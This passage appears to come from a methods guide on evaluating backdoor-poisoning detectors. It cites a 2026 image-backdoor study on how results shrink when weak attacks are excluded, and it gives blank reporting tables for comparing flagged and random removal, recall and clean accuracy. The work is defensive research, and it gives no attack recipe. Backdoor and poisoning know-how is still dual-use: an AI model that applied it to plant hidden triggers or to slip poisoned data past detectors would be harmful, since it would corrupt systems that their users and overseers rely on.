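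An average or a ranking may also depend on very few instances once the evaluator has excluded weak attacks. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026) compares how easy different image backdoors are to notice in the images, in the model's internal representations and in its weights. Of its 76 configurations, 15 had attack success below 60% and 25 below 80%. With the 80% cutoff, the attacks that ranked first for representations and for weights each had only one configuration left. They also ranked first without the cutoff, which makes the result more believable, but readers need to know how many configurations remained to judge it.

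### A table to fill in

Individual results can't be recovered from averages, so it helps to publish a record for every training run. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* stores each run's dataset, model architecture, poisoning rate, target class, random seed, attack settings, attack success, clean accuracy and list of poison samples. A detector test should add the IDs of the flagged samples and of the samples in each random removal.

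For each attack instance, the evaluator can fill in one copy of this table:

| Samples removed | Number removed | Poison samples left | Training seeds | Attack success in each run | Clean performance in each run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | | | | |
| Flagged set | | | | | |
| Random, equal size (one row per draw) | | | | | |
| Chosen by a simple score, equal size | | | | | |
| All poison | | 0 | | | |

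One more table covers the evaluation as a whole:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number of attack methods, targets, poison draws and training sets | |
| Random choices that each seed controls | |
| Training runs per instance and condition | |
| Detector runs per instance, and share of flagged samples common to all of them | |
| Test prompts per model, and whether every model got the same ones | |
| Minimum attack success, and number of instances below it | |
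| Recall: average, median and worst instance | |
| False positive rate: average, median and worst instance | |
| Attack success after flagged removal: average, median and worst instance | |
| Worst instance again, with new training seeds | |
| Average difference from random removal, with a 95% interval from resampling instances | |
| Instances where only flagged removal stopped the attack, instances where only random removal did, and exact p | |
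| Change in clean performance: average and worst instance | |
| Share of data removed from each poison-free dataset | |
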